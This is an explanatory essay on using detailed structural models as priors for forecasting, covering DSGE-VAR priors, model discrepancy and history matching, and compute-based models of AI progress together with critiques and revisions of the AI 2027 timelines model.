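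Del Negro and Schorfheide explain their prior as a thought experiment. A forecaster simulates some quarters of data with the DSGE model, adds them to the real data and fits the VAR to the combined set. The parameter λ is the ratio of simulated to real observations, so with 80 real quarters, a λ of 0.6 means adding 48 simulated ones.

Random simulations would give a slightly different prior each time. Del Negro and Schorfheide therefore skip the simulation and calculate the averages that an endless one would produce, then give them the weight of λT observations, where T is the number of real ones. For given structural parameters θ, the posterior mean of the coefficients is

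$$\tilde\Phi(\theta) = \left(\lambda T\,\Gamma^*_{xx}(\theta) + X'X\right)^{-1}\left(\lambda T\,\Gamma^*_{xy}(\theta) + X'Y\right)$$

Y contains the real observations and X the lagged values used to predict them. Γ*_xx and Γ*_xy are the expected products of the same quantities under the DSGE model. Without the terms in λ, this is the least-squares formula.

With one predictor that varies equally in the real and artificial data, the formula becomes a weighted average,

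$$\tilde\phi = \frac{\lambda\phi^* + \hat\phi}{\lambda + 1}$$

where φ* is the coefficient implied by the structural model and φ̂ is the least-squares estimate. If φ* is 0.8 and φ̂ is 0.4, a λ of 0.6 gives 0.55, a λ of 1 gives 0.6 and a λ of 5 gives 0.73.

At λ = 0 the structural model has no influence, and the result is the ordinary VAR. As λ goes to infinity, the coefficients approach the values implied by the structural model. The real data still matter in that limit, because the forecaster also uses them to update which values of the 13 structural parameters are probable. With data from 1959 to 1979, for example, the 90% range for long-run quarterly growth narrows from 0.10–0.92% in the prior to 0.47–1.02% with λ = 1 and 0.62–1.05% with λ = 10.

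The coin from the introduction works the same way. Its prior was worth four imaginary flips, so λ was 2 when there were two real flips and 0.04 when there were 100. A fixed λ gives the prior the same share of the weight however much data arrives, so a forecaster who updates every year has to choose λ again as the record gets longer. If λ stayed at 2, the prior would be worth 200 imaginary flips by the time there were 100 real ones, and 63 heads would give an estimate of 54% instead of 62.5%.

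### Choosing λ from the data

Del Negro and Schorfheide choose the λ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all parameter values, with each value weighted by its prior probability:

$$p_\lambda(Y) = \int p_\lambda(Y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Picking the λ that fits the past best would always give zero, because an unrestricted VAR can match the past at least as closely as a restricted one. Using the marginal likelihood avoids this, because a very loose prior spreads its probability over many possible histories and so gives little to the one that happened. A very tight prior concentrates its probability on a few histories, which raises the marginal likelihood only if the real one is among them.

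Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*, show the tradeoff for a model with a single coefficient and an error variance of 1:

$$\ln p(Y \mid \lambda) = -\frac{T}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{T}{2}\tilde\sigma^2(\lambda) - \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\hat\gamma_0}{\lambda\gamma_0}\right)$$

The term σ̃² measures the misfit to past data and grows with λ. The last term is a penalty for flexibility and shrinks with λ. The variances of the real and artificial series are γ̂₀ and γ₀. If they are equal, the best value is

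$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{z^2 - 1}$$

where z is the gap between φ* and φ̂, measured in standard errors of φ̂. The structural model's share of the weight, λ/(1 + λ), is then simply 1/z². A gap of two standard errors gives it a quarter of the weight and a gap of three gives it a ninth. If the gap is one standard error or less, the best λ is infinite and the structural model gets all the weight.

This is a problem for short records because standard errors are large when there are few observations. z is then small, and the method may give the structural model full weight merely because the data are too weak to contradict it. The growth example shows how unstable the weight can be. The measurement of 20 is 2.5 standard errors from the prior mean of 10, so the prior gets 16% of the weight and the estimate is 18.4. A measurement of 13 would be less than one standard error away, and the estimate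 would stay at 10.

A fully Bayesian forecaster would avoid this jump by averaging over many values of λ. Del Negro and Schorfheide report that averaging makes little difference in their application, where 80 quarters of data on three variables provide far more information than one measurement. Their marginal likelihood usually peaks near λ = 0.6 and is nearly flat from 0.5 to 2, so even 20 years of quarterly data give only a rough estimate of the best weight for the theory.

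### Forecast comparisons

To test the method, Del Negro and Schorfheide made forecasts at 90 dates from 1975 to 1997. At each date they estimated the models on the previous 80 quarters, chose λ from those quarters alone, and forecast up to four years ahead. They compared the results with an ordinary VAR and with a VAR that uses the popular Minnesota prior, which pulls each variable toward a random walk, where the best forecast is no change.

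The table gives the percentage reduction in root mean squared forecast error from using the DSGE prior. Negative numbers mean it did worse.

| Quarters ahead | Output: ordinary VAR | Output: Minnesota | Inflation: ordinary VAR | Inflation: Minnesota | Interest rate: ordinary VAR | Interest rate: Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 7.3 | −7.6 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −1.9 |
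| 8 | 12.4 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The comparison with the Minnesota prior is the harder test, since almost any sensible prior improves on an overfitted VAR. One quarter ahead, the prior based on economic theory hardly improves on the Minnesota prior for output and inflation, and it makes interest rate forecasts worse. Its advantage appears at long horizons.

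Long-range forecasts multiply coefficients together many times, so small errors in the coefficients compound. A coefficient of 0.95 leaves 44% of a disturbance after 16 quarters, while 0.90 leaves only 19%. A tighter prior reduces such errors, and the λ that gave the best forecasts in hindsight was larger for long horizons than for short ones. Beyond λ = 2, however, errors in the theory generally hurt the forecasts more than the reduction in noise helped. Overall accuracy fell sharply as λ approached infinity, though long-run forecasts of inflation and interest rates held up fairly well.

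Del Negro and Schorfheide do not claim that these results generalize, and they report no significance tests. Their output series is in 1996 dollars, so the forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s use revised figures that nobody had at the time. Forecasts made then would have been somewhat less accurate, though it is unclear whether using revised figures favors one method over another.

Many economists think the US central bank reacted more strongly to inflation after 1979 than before. Del Negro and Schorfheide also tried the harder problem of forecasting the effects of this change before it had occurred. Using data only up to mid-1979, they simulated the following years with the policy parameter ψ₁ at 1.1, roughly the old policy, and at 1.8, roughly the new one. An ordinary VAR gives the same forecast for both because it has no policy parameter. With the DSGE prior, the stronger reaction lowered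 the predicted variability of inflation to around the level that later occurred. The model did not predict the fall in the variability of output growth, which may have had other causes.

This result is encouraging, but it is not a true forecast, because the value of 1.8 came from studies of the later period. The method also assumes that corrections learned under the old policy still apply under the new one. A forecaster who uses a detailed model to anticipate a break in a trend has to make a similar assumption.

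### λ as a test of the structural model

Del Negro and colleagues (2007) also use λ to measure how wrong a structural model is. If the model's restrictions match the data well, the marginal likelihood should keep rising with λ or peak at a very large value. A peak at a small value means that loosening the restrictions improves the fit.

They test a larger DSGE model with seven variables, adding consumption, investment, hours worked and wages to the original three. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, two of the paper's authors, had earlier found that a similar model of the euro area fits better than standard VARs, which impressed central banks. Del Negro and colleagues ran the comparison for the United States with two overlapping 30-year samples:

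| Log marginal likelihood | 1970–2000 | 1974–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unrestricted VAR (λ = 0.33) | −1148 | −1123 |
| Best intermediate λ | −1077 | −1049 |
| DSGE model | −1162 | −1118 |

When only the DSGE model and the loose VAR are compared, the later sample favors the DSGE model by about 150 to 1, but the earlier one favors the VAR by more than a million to one. Moving the window by four years should not change the assessment of a theory of the whole economy. The intermediate version is strongly favored over both in each sample, with a peak between 0.75 and 1.25.

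In the later sample, its advantage over the DSGE model is 69 log points, or odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. Those odds are hard to take literally, because they hold only if the errors are exactly normal and the rest of the setup is right. The location of the peak is more useful, and it was similar in all 58 of the 30-year windows that Del Negro and colleagues examined.

The test can also show which assumptions matter. Removing habit formation, the assumption that people judge their consumption against what they consumed before, lowers the best marginal likelihood from −1049 to −1101 and moves the peak to a smaller λ. Removing the assumption that some prices and wages automatically follow past inflation lowers it only to −1058. When Del Negro and colleagues enforced the theory strictly, both changes looked very damaging: the marginal likelihood fell from −1118 to −1230 without habit formation and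 to −1139 without the price and wage assumption. Allowing for some error in the rest of the model showed that the price and wage assumption contributes little.

A finite peak is weaker evidence that the detailed model is wrong when data are scarce. In the one-coefficient case, z exceeds 1 about a third of the time even if the structural value is exactly right, so λ̂ would often be finite by chance. Del Negro and colleagues therefore also look at how much the marginal likelihood drops between the peak and λ = ∞.

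Forecasts from the 58 windows agree with the test. One quarter ahead, the intermediate version beat an ordinary VAR by 11% on a combined measure of all seven variables, and the version with λ = ∞ beat it by 4%. Two years ahead, the intermediate version's advantage was 9% and the λ = ∞ version's was roughly zero. At that horizon, the λ = ∞ version's errors for output were about twice those of the ordinary VAR.

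But the intermediate version's two-year forecasts of investment were 17% worse than the ordinary VAR's. The DSGE model assumes that output, consumption, investment and wages grow in proportion in the long run, but in these data they did not. Del Negro and colleagues also built this assumption into every VAR, including the ordinary one, so no value of λ could relax it. A parameter like λ adjusts trust only in the assumptions that the modeler has placed in the prior.

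A single λ also gives every part of the theory the same weight. Sims's *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably* (2016) extends the method so that the prior can be tighter at some frequencies than at others. A forecaster could then rely more on a model's long-run properties than on its quarter-to-quarter behavior. The investment forecasts show that a theory's long-run claims can be the ones that fail, although many economists would find it natural to trust them more.

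### A machine with a missing loss term

The DSGE prior lets the VAR's coefficients move away from the theory. Many calibrations instead keep a simulator's equations fixed and adjust only its parameters, so any flaw in the equations has to show up in the parameter values.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) study the consequences with a deliberately simple example, and O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives detailed figures for it. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort,

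$$\eta(x, \beta) = \beta x$$

where β is the machine's efficiency in the absence of losses. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

At an effort of 1, the machine produces 0.62 units of work instead of 0.65. At an effort of 4, it produces 2.17 instead of 2.60. O'Hagan fits the simulator to noisy measurements by regression, as if its equation were correct, and gets the following estimates of β, with standard deviations in parentheses:

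| Observations | Effort 0.1–2 | Effort 0.1–4 | Effort 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true value of 0.65. In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than 6 after 91. One sample of 31 observations gives 0.656, but this is luck, since unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605.

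The wrong estimate, 0.565, still describes the observed range fairly well, but its predictions get worse further outside that range. At an effort of 6, just outside the range used for the middle column, it predicts 3.4 units of work and the machine produces 3.0. At an effort of 20, it predicts 11.3 units and the machine produces 6.5.

The estimates also change with the range of effort, from 0.605 at low effort to 0.529 at high effort. A real efficiency parameter should be the same over every range. In yearly forecasting, if a supposedly constant parameter keeps moving in one direction as new data arrive, the model may be missing a term. However, O'Hagan notes that seeing the curvature takes a lot of data even in this simple case.

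His second example is closer to a forecasting problem. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator models the temperature at time t as θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the real temperature follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5) and peaks at 12.2 degrees at time 2.24. The simulator also has a peak, and when fitted to 91 observations between times 0.1 and 1, it matches the early rise. But it puts the peak at 19.4 degrees at time 5.0, with standard deviations of only 1.55 for the height and 0.47 for the time.

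Extending the observations to time 4, past the peak, improves the estimated peak, which moves to 11.9 degrees at time 2.52. But the estimate of θ₁, the initial heating rate, rises from 10.6 to 12.8, further from the true value of 10. The parameters shift to compensate for the wrong equation, so one estimate can improve while another gets worse.

### Adding the discrepancy to the equation

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed an explicit term for the simulator's error in 2001. Their equation for observation i is

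$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

or observation = simulator + discrepancy + measurement error. In ordinary regression, errors are independent from one observation to the next. The discrepancy δ is instead an unknown function of x, so if the simulator is too high at one level of effort, it is probably too high at nearby levels too.

Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior. This is a probability distribution over curves, which a modeler specifies through the correlation between the values at any two points. A common choice is

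$$\text{Cov}\left(\delta(x), \delta(x')\right) = \sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where σ sets the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ sets how quickly it can change. The prior mean is zero everywhere, so positive and negative errors are equally likely beforehand.

For the simple machine, this makes the posterior distribution of β much wider. It no longer concentrates around a wrong value as data accumulate, but O'Hagan finds that it still misses 0.65. Predictions within the observed range are good and improve with more data, but more data from that range does not improve predictions beyond it.

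The parameter remains uncertain because the data determine only the sum of the simulator and the discrepancy. For any β, there is a discrepancy that reproduces the real machine exactly, namely δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx:

| Effort | Real work | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.03 |

Both columns fit perfectly, so only the prior can separate them. A prior centered on zero gives more probability to small discrepancies, which here means a β near 0.55 or 0.57. The true β requires a large discrepancy that always has the same sign, which is unlikely under a vague prior. The posterior therefore favors the same wrong values as the regression.

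Extrapolation fails for a related reason. The correlation in the formula fades with distance, so δ returns to its prior mean of zero far from the data, and the prediction relies on the simulator with its biased β. The prediction's uncertainty range is wide, partly because β is uncertain, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow. He judges the prediction acceptable at an effort of 6 and finds that it gets worse at higher values.

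The DSGE prior also has a discrepancy centered on zero, but it applies to the VAR's coefficients, and its variance shrinks as λ grows. A correction to a coefficient affects every future quarter, whereas a Gaussian process correction to the output disappears outside the range of the data. Neither approach is always right, because the detailed model's past errors may continue, grow or fade. A forecaster has to judge which will happen, since it can't be determined from observations inside the existing range.

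Knowing more about the missing process helps. O'Hagan requires the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These constraints describe how an engineer would expect friction to behave, without giving its formula. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan conclude that only realistic priors of this kind recover the true parameter value. To extrapolate, the modeler also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves outside the observed range, which O'Hagan calls seriously challenging.

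The *Discussion* in the mogp-emulator software documentation goes further and treats discrepancy as a modeling device that has no true value and represents a very complicated difference between model and reality in a simple form. This seems right for most forecasting models, whose parameters are rarely defined as clearly as the efficiency of a frictionless machine. If a parameter is only there to tune the model, a biased value matters only as far as it makes the predictions worse.

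### Ruling out parameter values

History matching asks less of the data. Instead of estimating the most probable parameter values, it discards those that could not plausibly have produced the observations, as the 0.17 °C cut did for FaIR. The usual measure is implausibility,

$$I(\theta) = \frac{|z - \eta(\theta)|}{\sqrt{s_\delta^2 + s_\varepsilon^2}}$$

where s_δ and s_ε are the standard deviations of the discrepancy and the measurement error. If an emulator stands in for a slow simulator, its own error variance goes under the square root too. Modelers commonly reject values with an implausibility above 3, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. They can then run the simulator again in the region that remains, improve the emulator there, and repeat the process.

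The simple machine shows how much depends on s_δ. Suppose someone measures its work at efforts of 1 and 4, gets the exact values, 0.619 and 2.167, and believes the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Assumed discrepancy (standard deviation) | β allowed at effort 1 | β allowed at effort 4 | β allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.65 | 0.53–0.55 | nothing |
| 5% of output | 0.52–0.72 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.52–0.62 |
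| 10% of output | 0.43–0.81 | 0.38–0.70 | 0.43–0.70 |

With no allowance for discrepancy, every value of β is ruled out. This is useful to know, and a Bayesian posterior would not show it on its own. A posterior always adds up to one, so if every parameter value fits badly, it concentrates on the least bad and can look quite precise.

An empty result can have several causes. The measurement error or the discrepancy may be larger than assumed, or the equations may lack an important process. In a model with dozens of parameters, the search may also have missed a small region of acceptable values. It makes sense to check for this first, since it only takes more runs, and then to see which observations conflict. Here each measurement allows some values of β, but the ranges do not overlap. Fitting the measurement at higher effort requires a lower efficiency, which suggests a loss that grows with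 effort.

Raising the tolerance until some parameter values remain does not ensure that it is large enough. In the 5% row, the remaining range looks reasonable but excludes the true value of 0.65, because the discrepancy at an effort of 4 is 20% of the machine's output. Choosing the tolerance this way also uses the same observations twice, first to set the tolerance and then to reject values.

Statisticians call discrepancy internal if experiments on the simulator can reveal it, and external if they cannot. A modeler can estimate internal discrepancy without real-world observations by letting a supposedly constant parameter drift, perturbing the inputs or switching between alternative equations, then seeing how much the output changes. For the machine, letting β vary by 10% with effort would change the output by up to 10%, which gives a starting value for s_δ. External discrepancy comes from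 processes that nobody thought to include, and modelers have to judge its size.

Other researchers combine the methods. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses history matching, Gaussian processes and importance sampling, which reweights random draws. Such combinations can make the calculation more practical, but they cannot remove the ambiguity between β and δ. That requires outside information, such as a direct measurement of the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where friction hardly matters.

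## Detailed models of AI progress as sources of priors

A forecaster of AI capabilities can take a prior from several detailed models, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. All three simulate AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. These models are much younger than Earth system models, and their forecasts have shifted by years, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to new data.

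### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

A forecaster could extend a benchmark trend instead of using these models. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks they can't do at all.

His main example is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation, so extrapolating every capability in it to 2025 would have missed the ones that turned out to matter most.

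Erdil finds the same problem in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In his estimate, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would pay off for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15%, total productivity rises by about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of today's language models, but he expects AI in ten years to do many tasks that current systems can't.

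His alternative starts from the human brain, which performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second and learns with about 10²⁴ operations over 30 years. The largest training runs have already passed 10²⁴, so he concludes that the field lacks only a good enough algorithm. He assumes that the compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the field has already used, at most about 10³⁰, and 10⁴⁵, an upper bound on the compute used by evolution. If cumulative use grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for model error, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

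The 10% is a rough figure, since spreading the probability evenly only expresses ignorance. The argument about missing capabilities is stronger, and it is a reason to use recent data for the next year or two of a forecast and a detailed model after that. This only helps if the detailed model's assumptions about untested capabilities are better than extrapolating a straight line.

### How the three models work

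Each model needs a rule for how much effective compute full automation requires, a rule for how much AI contributes to research before full automation, and an equation for how research effort improves algorithms.

Davidson's compute requirement comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" method, which estimates how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson splits software and hardware research into many tasks and sets a gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do all of them. Research input depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute available for experiments and the compute available to run AI workers. More research input produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute and allow AI to automate more tasks.

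Suppose the gap in effective compute is four orders of magnitude, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and closing the gap takes four years. If partial automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows 6.25-fold a year and closing the gap takes 2.9 years. Sarma and colleagues note that the parameters for automating research are highly uncertain and dominate the Full Takeoff Model's output.

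GATE adds the rest of the economy. Its first module turns investment into effective compute, its second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and its third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which pays for more AI. Hardware and software efficiency follow equations of the same form. For software efficiency S and research spending I, the equation is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

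The left side is the growth rate of S, and θ sets how productive research is overall. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With φ = 1 and λ = 0.5, for example, spending has to quadruple every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, and the Full Takeoff Model uses it too.

The two research equations have six parameters between them, and GATE has many more for automation, investment and physical limits. One of these, m, sets how far running an AI system for longer can substitute for training a larger one:

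$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{training}} \times \iota^{1/m}$$

Here ι is the factor by which developers can increase the compute used to run the system. With m = 2, a system trained on 10³⁰ operations becomes as capable as one trained on 10³¹ when developers run it with 100 times as much compute. Algorithmic improvements in GATE apply to all existing chips, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones.

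Research in GATE's equations depends on spending, so AI speeds up AI research mainly by making the economy richer and further investment more worthwhile. GATE assumes a benevolent planner who chooses investment to maximize the long-run value of consumption. A compact model fitted to its spending path would therefore start from what a planner should invest, which may differ from what companies do invest. *GATE* also lists several omissions, including limits on training data and new kinds of work that appear as automation spreads.

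The AI Futures Model simulates research inside a leading AI company. It extrapolates METR's time horizons, rather than comparing AI with the brain, to estimate when AI will become an Automated Coder, which could replace the company's entire coding staff. It then simulates the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, the model simulates how fast AI improves itself. Its inputs include the company's computing power and research staff, and its main output is how AI's ability to automate and accelerate AI research changes over time.

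The third stage could be fast or slow. With the median parameters, if taste alone improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress slows unless compute also grows. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses. The researcher Thomas Kwa has condensed the model to eight parameters.

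| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Comparison with the brain | Comparison with the brain | Extrapolated time horizons |
| How AI speeds up AI research | Takes over research tasks | Raises output, which funds research | Takes over coding, then research taste |
| Main outputs | Effective compute, tasks automated, speed of takeoff | Effective compute, tasks automated, economic growth | Research speedup, milestone dates |
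| Central forecast | AGI in 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer inputs | AGI in 2034 | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

### Outputs a compact model can match

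Effective compute is the easiest output to use because all three models track it over time, it can serve as a compact model's main variable, and a forecaster can compare its training compute component with published estimates.

The share of tasks automated is also a series, but the field has no standard yearly measurement of it. A compact model can copy the detailed model's path, but observations can do little to correct that path. Milestone dates provide even less information, because each run gives only one date per milestone. A compact model with fast growth and a high threshold for full automation can produce the same date as one with slow growth and a low threshold.

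None of the three has a benchmark index such as the ECI among its main outputs. To use one, a forecaster has to add an equation that links it to effective compute E, for example

$$\text{ECI} = a + b\log_{10}E$$

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the relationship has this form (*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, 2025). The values of a and b have to come from data. Suppose b is 10, so that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points to the index, and the model predicts such a rise next year. If the index rises by 15 points instead, we can't tell from the index alone whether effective compute grew about 32-fold or b is really 15.

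The AI Futures Model contains one observed series, the time horizon. But the project has already used METR's data to set the model's parameters, so a forecaster who takes a prior from the model should update only on newer results.

A forecaster also has to decide whether to keep the detailed model's correlations. In the AI Futures Model, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoffs. Research taste improves at least as explosively as in the project's earlier takeoff model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, doubts this correlation. He suspects a late arrival could lead to an extremely fast takeoff because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. As in the climate example from Ribes and colleagues, the correlation determines how much an observation about the next few years changes the forecast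 for later years.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

With updated inputs, the three models give dates between the late 2020s and 2034. These similar dates are weaker evidence than they would be if the models were independent. All three reduce AI progress largely to effective compute. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use the same kind of comparison with the brain, and the AI Futures Project says the Full Takeoff Model inspired many of its modelling choices. They also rely on the same short stretch of history, so an error in estimates of past compute growth or algorithmic progress would probably affect all three.

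If three forecasts each have an error with a standard deviation of 4 years and the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2.3 years. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation is 3.7 years, hardly better than a single forecast's.

Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic about agreement between forecasting methods. They argue that the shift toward earlier dates is more credible because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it, though they acknowledge that every method has significant limitations. Surveys and markets add some evidence, but they may not be independent of the models, since respondents and traders can read them.

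The other problem is that the record of AI progress is short. Smith and colleagues had 173 years of temperatures for FaIR, while the METR report behind the AI Futures Project's first timelines model had 11 data points. Sarma and colleagues say that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has had systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing, and call for scrutiny comparable to what climate models receive.

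The Full Takeoff Model has had one informal test. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, correcting those inputs moves the median forecast from about 2040 to about 2030. The change came from the inputs rather than the equations, as it did with FaIR's newer emissions data.

### The curve in the April 2025 model

The AI Futures Project published an earlier timelines model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. Two months later, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code and equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

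The model extrapolated the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. Its forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out the equation, which the project had not published. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction per doubling, the horizon after time t is

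$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α. With a first doubling time T₀ of 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that happens after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, even if it is a nanosecond. The April model also fixed α at 0.1, with no uncertainty, although few other parameters affected the result as much.

The following figures show how much α matters. They start from a horizon of 15 minutes, as the April model did, and leave out any speedup from AI doing AI research.

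| Reduction per doubling | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 hours | 10 hours | 64 hours | Never |
| 5% | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 249 hours | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 1.9 hours | 38 hours | 9,900 hours | 3.75 years |

After one year, the curves are too close to tell apart with a noisy measurement. A forecaster also doesn't know the first doubling time exactly, and a plain exponential that doubles every 4.1 months would also reach 1.9 hours after a year. By the time the data clearly favor one curve, much of the forecast period will have passed.

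titotal shows the same thing with past data. He fitted the project's type of curve and another curve with three parameters to METR's results, and the two fits were almost indistinguishable. The first gives an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

His other main objection was that the April model itself fitted the past poorly. It included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, starting at about 1.1. When titotal ran the equations backwards to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. One of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

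The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. The code interpolated the whole multiplier geometrically, so its value was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 halfway between 1.1 and the 8.5 assumed for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, though the project admits that this was partly luck and that it had not run the test before publishing.

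The project paid titotal $500 and corrected several other problems that he and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. These corrections and a few smaller fixes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

But the project defends the accelerating curve and says it should have given that curve more weight. It argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. It also expects skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from one long task to another, which would make later doublings easier. It responds to the nanosecond problem by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy it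 is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI already is.

This reply addresses the nanosecond example but not the choice of α. Lifland's intuitive estimates of how much harder some doublings are than others implied an α of about 0.07 between hours and weeks and about 0.3 between weeks and years. The project settled on a median of 0.08 for its next model. It agrees with titotal that many curves fit the data and says it relies mainly on conceptual arguments. So α is a prior based on judgement, and a compact model that copies it should give it a wide range.

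An outside commentator argues in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too much. A close match to a dozen noisy points is a poor test of a yearly forecast. Running the multiplier backwards was a better test because it exposed an error that the forecasts alone did not show.

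titotal also noticed that a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the authors had compared with new METR results, did not come from the timelines model. The AI Futures Project apologized and explained that it was a simplified illustration, which also turned out to contain a bug. The illustrated curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path, so results that matched it were actually ahead of the model's forecast. To score a forecast a year later, a forecaster needs the model's own saved output.

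### What moved the median by five years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model predicts December 2031, about 3 to 5 years later. The project says modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did, and it breaks down the five-year difference. The classification in the last column is approximate.

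| Change | Delay in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 | Data |
| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 | Structure, including a bug fix |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 | Judgement about inputs |
| Compute for experiments limits research | 1 | Structure |

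The two-year change has two parts. The first comes from dropping the April model's implicit assumption that software progress does not get harder. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled research effort, progress would stay twice as fast forever, whereas in an equation like GATE's with a positive φ, the extra speed fades. The second part comes from assuming smaller speedups from AI systems that fall short of a superhuman coder, and the interpolation bug accounts for about half of this part.

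Only 0.6 of the five years clearly comes from new observations, and even that figure is uncertain because it leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% time horizon. A forecaster who had kept the April equations and updated their parameters with 2025 data would have moved the date by a year at most. The other changes required someone to notice that the equations were wrong, as with the missing friction term in O'Hagan's machine.

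A forecaster can allow for this by widening the prior. Suppose a model's simulations give a date with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the forecaster adds a structural error with a standard deviation of 4 years because of the five-year revision. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 years. The 4-year figure is a guess based on one group's revisions, but leaving it out means assuming that the current equations are right.

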